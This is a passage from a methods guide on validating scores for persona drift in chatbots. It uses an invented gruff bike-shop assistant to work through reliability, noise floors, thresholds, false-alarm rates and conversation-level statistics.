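| Reliability | Does the score survive small, reasonable changes of method? | Recalculate it with a similar encoder and reworded probes |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an independent measure? | Have people rate the same answers for drift |
| Discriminant and incremental validity | Does it add anything to topic, style and length? | Predict the human ratings from topic and length, then add the score |
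| Known groups | Does it separate clear cases? | Compare the clear examples of drift with the in-character ones |
| Criterion validity | Does it predict an outcome that matters? | See whether high scores go with unsafe bikes leaving the shop |

If a score is meant to measure manner as well as rule-following, "style" in the third check should mean incidental features, such as straight or curly apostrophes, because gruffness is part of what the developer wants to measure.

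To measure reliability, the protocol recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which the ADHD study used to measure agreement between its raters. An ordinary correlation ignores differences in level. If one encoder gives three answers distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and another gives them 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, the correlation is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is about 0.01. Either encoder would work for ranking the answers, but an alarm set at 0.10 would go off for all three answers with the second encoder and for none with the first.

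*The Proxy Presumption* applies two of the cards to a score for gratitude in a collection of comments that people had labelled by emotion. Eight versions of the score, with different encoders, pooling and text cleaning, had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.97 and an ICC of 0.85. But a set of topic features explained 78 per cent of the variance in the score. Those features came from word counts, which presumably included "thanks", so some of the apparent confounding was probably gratitude itself. The score also added information beyond topic, length and style, raising the AUROC for predicting the human label from 0.966 to 0.983.

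*The Proxy Presumption* reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed text measures of social concepts. It found that 11 properly reported reliability, but none had fully ruled out other explanations for their scores, such as topic and style. The protocol is largely untried, since its proposers have not yet carried out all of it on one dataset.

### Estimating the noise floor

The developer measures the noise floor first, because every other result is compared with it. The developer starts many new conversations that contain only Ines's system prompt and asks the same probe in each, at the temperature real users will get. Five of the answers become the reference set. The distance from each remaining answer to that set, calculated the same way as for late answers, shows how much Ines's answers vary when no conversation has come before the probe.

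The spread of these distances matters as much as their average. If fresh answers average 0.08 but one in twenty exceeds 0.13, a late answer at 0.12 is unremarkable. It is hard to estimate from a small sample how often large distances occur. If none of n fresh answers exceeds a threshold, the true rate of exceeding it could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), so the false alarm rate could be 3 per cent even if a hundred answers produce no false alarms.

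At temperature zero, repeated answers may be identical, which would make the noise floor zero. Rewording the probe a dozen ways restores some variation. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026), a study of how simulated personalities respond to life events, gave a questionnaire twice before any event to measure how much scores changed on their own. It also repeated the events in new wording. The original and reworded events moved a trait in the same direction in 80 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

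### Cases that should and should not raise the score

The developer now needs two kinds of altered answers. The score should rise for those in which the persona has changed and stay near the noise floor for those in which only something irrelevant has changed. The table shows invented results for a score based on a style embedding. The reference answer is "I won't return a bike with bad brakes." Each AUROC compares 50 altered answers with 50 fresh ones.

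| Change | Example | Should the score rise? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another persona | "What a fab little bike! Where are we off to?" | Yes | 0.99 |
| Style only | "I'm so sorry, but I couldn't possibly return it with those brakes!" | Yes | 0.93 |
| Values only | "I'll return a bike with bad brakes." | Yes | 0.51 |
| Paraphrase in her voice | "Bad brakes? Bike stays here." | No | 0.55 |
| New topic | "Carbon frame for touring? Waste of money." | No | 0.74 |
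| Longer answer | "I won't return a bike with bad brakes. Not today. Not for cash." | No | 0.62 |

Pooling the 150 answers that should raise the score gives an AUROC of 0.81, the average of the three results. This respectable average hides that the score ranks answers with reversed values no better than chance. With 50 answers in each group, the margin of error around an AUROC of 0.5 is about ±0.11, so the true figure for values might be 0.6 but is very unlikely to be 0.8. With ten answers in each group, the margin would be about ±0.26.

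A measure can detect one kind of fault reliably and fail on another, and averaging its results would hide the difference. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) introduced faults into simulated users to test which measures would detect them. One measure, based on the kinds of conversational acts the users performed, ranked the sound version above the faulty one 99 per cent of the time when the fault was in the user's profile, but only 13 per cent of the time when the fault was favouritism towards an agent.

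Telling one persona from another is the easiest test for a drift score, so passing it means little. In the ADHD study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, observers gave the strongest personas an average of 20.0 points and the mildest 0.35 in stories written without any preceding conversation. During conversations, persona expression faded by 3.5 points. A drift score could separate the two personas every time and still be far too coarse to register that fading. The style and value edits should therefore include small ones, such as adding a single courtesy or softening "must" to "should".

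People need to read the altered answers before the developer trusts them, because an edit meant to change only values may also change the voice. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) made persona-inconsistent answers by altering traits, then had annotators rate a sample of 150 groups of answers to check that they still showed the intended contrast. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which tests how stored memories about a user affect a model's reasoning, removed 79 of its 329 questions after one round of human checks. It also helps if the same person or model writes every kind of edit, because otherwise the score may reflect who wrote the text.

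Given the results in the table, the developer could use the score to see which of two system prompts keeps Ines gruff for longer, provided the probes are the same. The score could also flag answers late in a conversation for someone to check for a change of manner. Even a score that stays low can't show that she still refuses to release unsafe bikes. A new topic also raises the score, so it is unsuitable for ordinary turns unless the developer compares answers to the same message.

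The developer then has to repeat all of these tests, without readjusting anything, on answers that somebody else has written. The formula that seemed to fix the drift guard in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* failed at this step. A method can also work on one genre and fail on another, so testing it on only one can be badly misleading. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave the style encoder from Wegmann and colleagues 500-word passages, each with two possible continuations, one by the original author and one by a model. The encoder had to pick the human one by its similarity to the passage. When the model was GPT-4o, the encoder was right every time on podcast transcripts but only 55 per cent of the time on academic prose, where guessing would get 50. GPT-4o, acting as a judge on the same texts, scored 33 per cent on the transcripts and 96 per cent on fiction.

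### Thresholds and false alarms

An alarm's threshold has to change with the probe as well as with the encoder. Suppose 5 per cent of fresh answers to "Do you return bikes with bad brakes?" score above 0.13. Fresh answers to "What matters most in your job?" will vary more, because there are more ways to answer in character. Perhaps 30 per cent of them will score above 0.13, which means six times as many false alarms. False alarm rates will also differ by topic if Ines has one stock line about brakes and a dozen opinions about frames.

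Each probe should have its own threshold, set from its noise floor, for example at the distance that 1 per cent of fresh answers exceed. The threshold should then be tested on different answers, because reusing the ones that set it would make it look more accurate than it is. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* follows this rule for its judge, which it calibrates on separate examples that include clear successes, clear failures, ambiguous turns and cases of social pressure.

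Even a threshold that passes its test can produce mostly false alarms when drift is rare. Sensitivity is the share of drifted turns that trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of unchanged turns that don't. If p is the share of turns that have drifted, then the share of alarms that are right is

(p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

If 1 per cent of 10,000 turns have drifted, a detector with 70 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity catches 70 of the 100 drifted turns. It also flags 30 per cent of the 9,900 unchanged turns, which is 2,970 false alarms. Only 70 of the 3,040 alarms, or about 2.3 per cent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 99.3 per cent. Showing that it is that high would take more than 400 fresh answers with no false alarms.

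Drift rates vary widely in practice. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) counted drift in 455 of 4,338 turns (10.5 per cent) by a spoken assistant for older adults. It counted departures from the care role, which is broader than persona drift in some ways and narrower in others. During memory check-ins, the rate reached 30 per cent about three quarters of the way through. In sessions where people talked about their past, it never rose above 6 per cent in any tenth of the session. If the detector from the example flagged a turn, it would be right half the time at that point in the check-ins, but at most 13 per cent of the time in the sessions about the past.

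Developers sometimes wait for several alarms in a row to reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would lower the rate from 30 per cent of unchanged turns to 9 per cent of unchanged pairs of turns. But false alarms tend to cluster, because an unusual topic lasts for more than one turn. Waiting also misses brief drift. In the care study, drift episodes lasted 2.1 turns on average, so a rule that required three alarms in a row would have missed many of them.

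### From turns to whole conversations

To compare systems, developers usually reduce each conversation to a single number. The table shows four ways to do this for three invented conversations, each measured at five equally spaced points.

| Conversation | Distances | Mean | Slope per step | Area under the curve | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
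| Different from the start | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| One brief break | 0.02, 0.02, 0.42, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the three. The area is nearly the mean multiplied by the length of the conversation, but it gives the first and last measurements half weight, so the brief break in the middle scores higher. The slope is the natural choice for a claim that a remedy slows drift, like those in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, but a straight line fits badly if the persona fades and recovers. This seems common in the care sessions, where in five of six types drift was rare at the start and peaked after the midpoint but before the end.

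Only the maximum shows the brief break clearly, but it also picks up more noise as conversations get longer. If each of 20 unchanged turns has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding a threshold, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A threshold for the maximum therefore has to be based on the maximum scores of whole unchanged conversations of the same length.

The uncertainty of any summary depends more on the number of conversations than on the number of turns, because turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, and so resemble one another. This effect can be strong. In the care study, 160 of the 449 sessions (36 per cent) contained at least one drifted turn, whereas roughly two thirds would have if the drifted turns had been scattered at random.

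With m turns per conversation and a correlation of ρ between turns of the same conversation, N turns contain about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Fifty conversations of 20 turns give 1,000 turns, but if ρ is 0.3 they are worth only about 149. Treating all 1,000 as independent would make the standard error 2.6 times too small, enough to turn an ordinary fluctuation into a highly significant result.

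One remedy is to bootstrap over conversations. A program draws 50 conversations at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping each one's turns together, and recalculates the summary. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the results gives a confidence interval. If several conversations share a persona and the claim is about personas in general, the program should draw personas instead.

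Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues used the other common remedy, a mixed-effects model:

score = overall mean + persona + model + prompt wording + conversation + turn + remainder

The conversation term lets all the scores from one conversation be high or low together. It accounted for 5.7 per cent of the variance in the observers' ratings, and the residual accounted for about 6.9 per cent. This implies a correlation of 0.45 between ratings of the same conversation after accounting for the other terms. Part of that correlation must arise because each rating covered all the turns so far, so later ratings included earlier text.

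The turn term accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the variation, but this can understate how much the ratings changed. The personas were so different from one another that persona alone accounted for 80.3 per cent, leaving little for anything else. The model also has a single turn effect for all personas, although ratings fell for the strongest ones and rose slightly for the mildest. A model that lets the effect of turn differ by persona is better suited to finding drift in such data.

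### Choosing something to validate against

Comparing a drift score with another measure is only informative if the other measure is accurate. Questionnaires are easy to run and give stable results, but those results can be inaccurate. In the ADHD study, models with no persona rated themselves at 14.7 on the 36-point scale, while observers who read their stories gave them 2.2. *Do AI Personas Grow?* found that questionnaire scores changed reproducibly after life events, but these changes had almost no relation to changes in the same personas' decisions, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.105 across eight models. Questionnaires designed for models can have the same problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a new 300-item questionnaire around things models do and gave it to 25 models, but still could not predict behaviour from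 it.

How well a model keeps to its persona also depends on the setting. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), the typical model kept to its persona's tastes in food 81.2 per cent of the time in a survey and 49.3 per cent in a chat. For media the figures were 85.1 and 49.0. The typical model kept to its persona's values and attitudes to risk much more consistently, at least 71.4 per cent of the time in every setting. A drift score that agreed perfectly with survey answers would therefore be a reasonable guide to a persona's attitude to risk in conversation, but a poor guide to its food choices.

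Some researchers deliberately use the persona's self-report as the standard. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives a persona the same questionnaire five times in shuffled order, takes the median score for each of six traits, and correlates this profile with profiles from the persona's choices in scenarios and its free-form answers. This tests whether the persona's description of itself matches what it does elsewhere. But correlation ignores a uniform shift in scores, so a persona that scored one point higher on all six traits in its free-form answers than in the questionnaire would still count as perfectly consistent.

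Observer ratings come closer to what users see. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues checked their three rating models against five psychologists, who independently rated 20 of the stories. The average ratings agreed very well (an ICC of 0.95, though the confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.99). But the 20 stories covered the full range from strong personas to none, and came from the experiment without conversations. The check shows that the models can recognise large differences between personas. It is much weaker evidence that they can recognise a persona fading by a few points at turn 18, when the models also agreed less with one another.

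Disagreement among raters limits how well any score can agree with them. If the errors in the score and in the criterion are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

If a drift score has a reliability of 0.85 and is compared with a single rater whose reliability is 0.69 (the agreement at turn 18), the expected correlation is at most 0.77, even if the score tracks drift perfectly apart from random error. Averaging three such raters raises their reliability to about 0.87 and the maximum expected correlation to 0.86. A modest correlation may therefore be due to unreliable ratings.

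High agreement between a drift score and its raters can be misleading because the two often share errors. If longer answers raise the distance and also make raters suspect drift, the score and the raters will agree whether or not the persona has changed. *The Proxy Presumption* warns that a correlation of 0.7 with human labels can come entirely from such a third factor. The style features in *ContextEcho* agree with its judge partly because both respond to hedging. Measuring agreement separately within groups of answers of similar length on the same topic removes the most obvious shared causes. Any agreement that remains shows that the score can stand in for those raters on that kind of text, which is useful if they are expensive, but it doesn't show that the raters are right.

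For Ines, the shop's record of bikes released with bad brakes would be a harder test, since neither the encoder nor a judge helped produce it. The protocol suggests pairing such an outcome with one that drift shouldn't affect, such as whether the customer paid by card. If the score predicts both equally well, it probably reflects the type of customer or repair.
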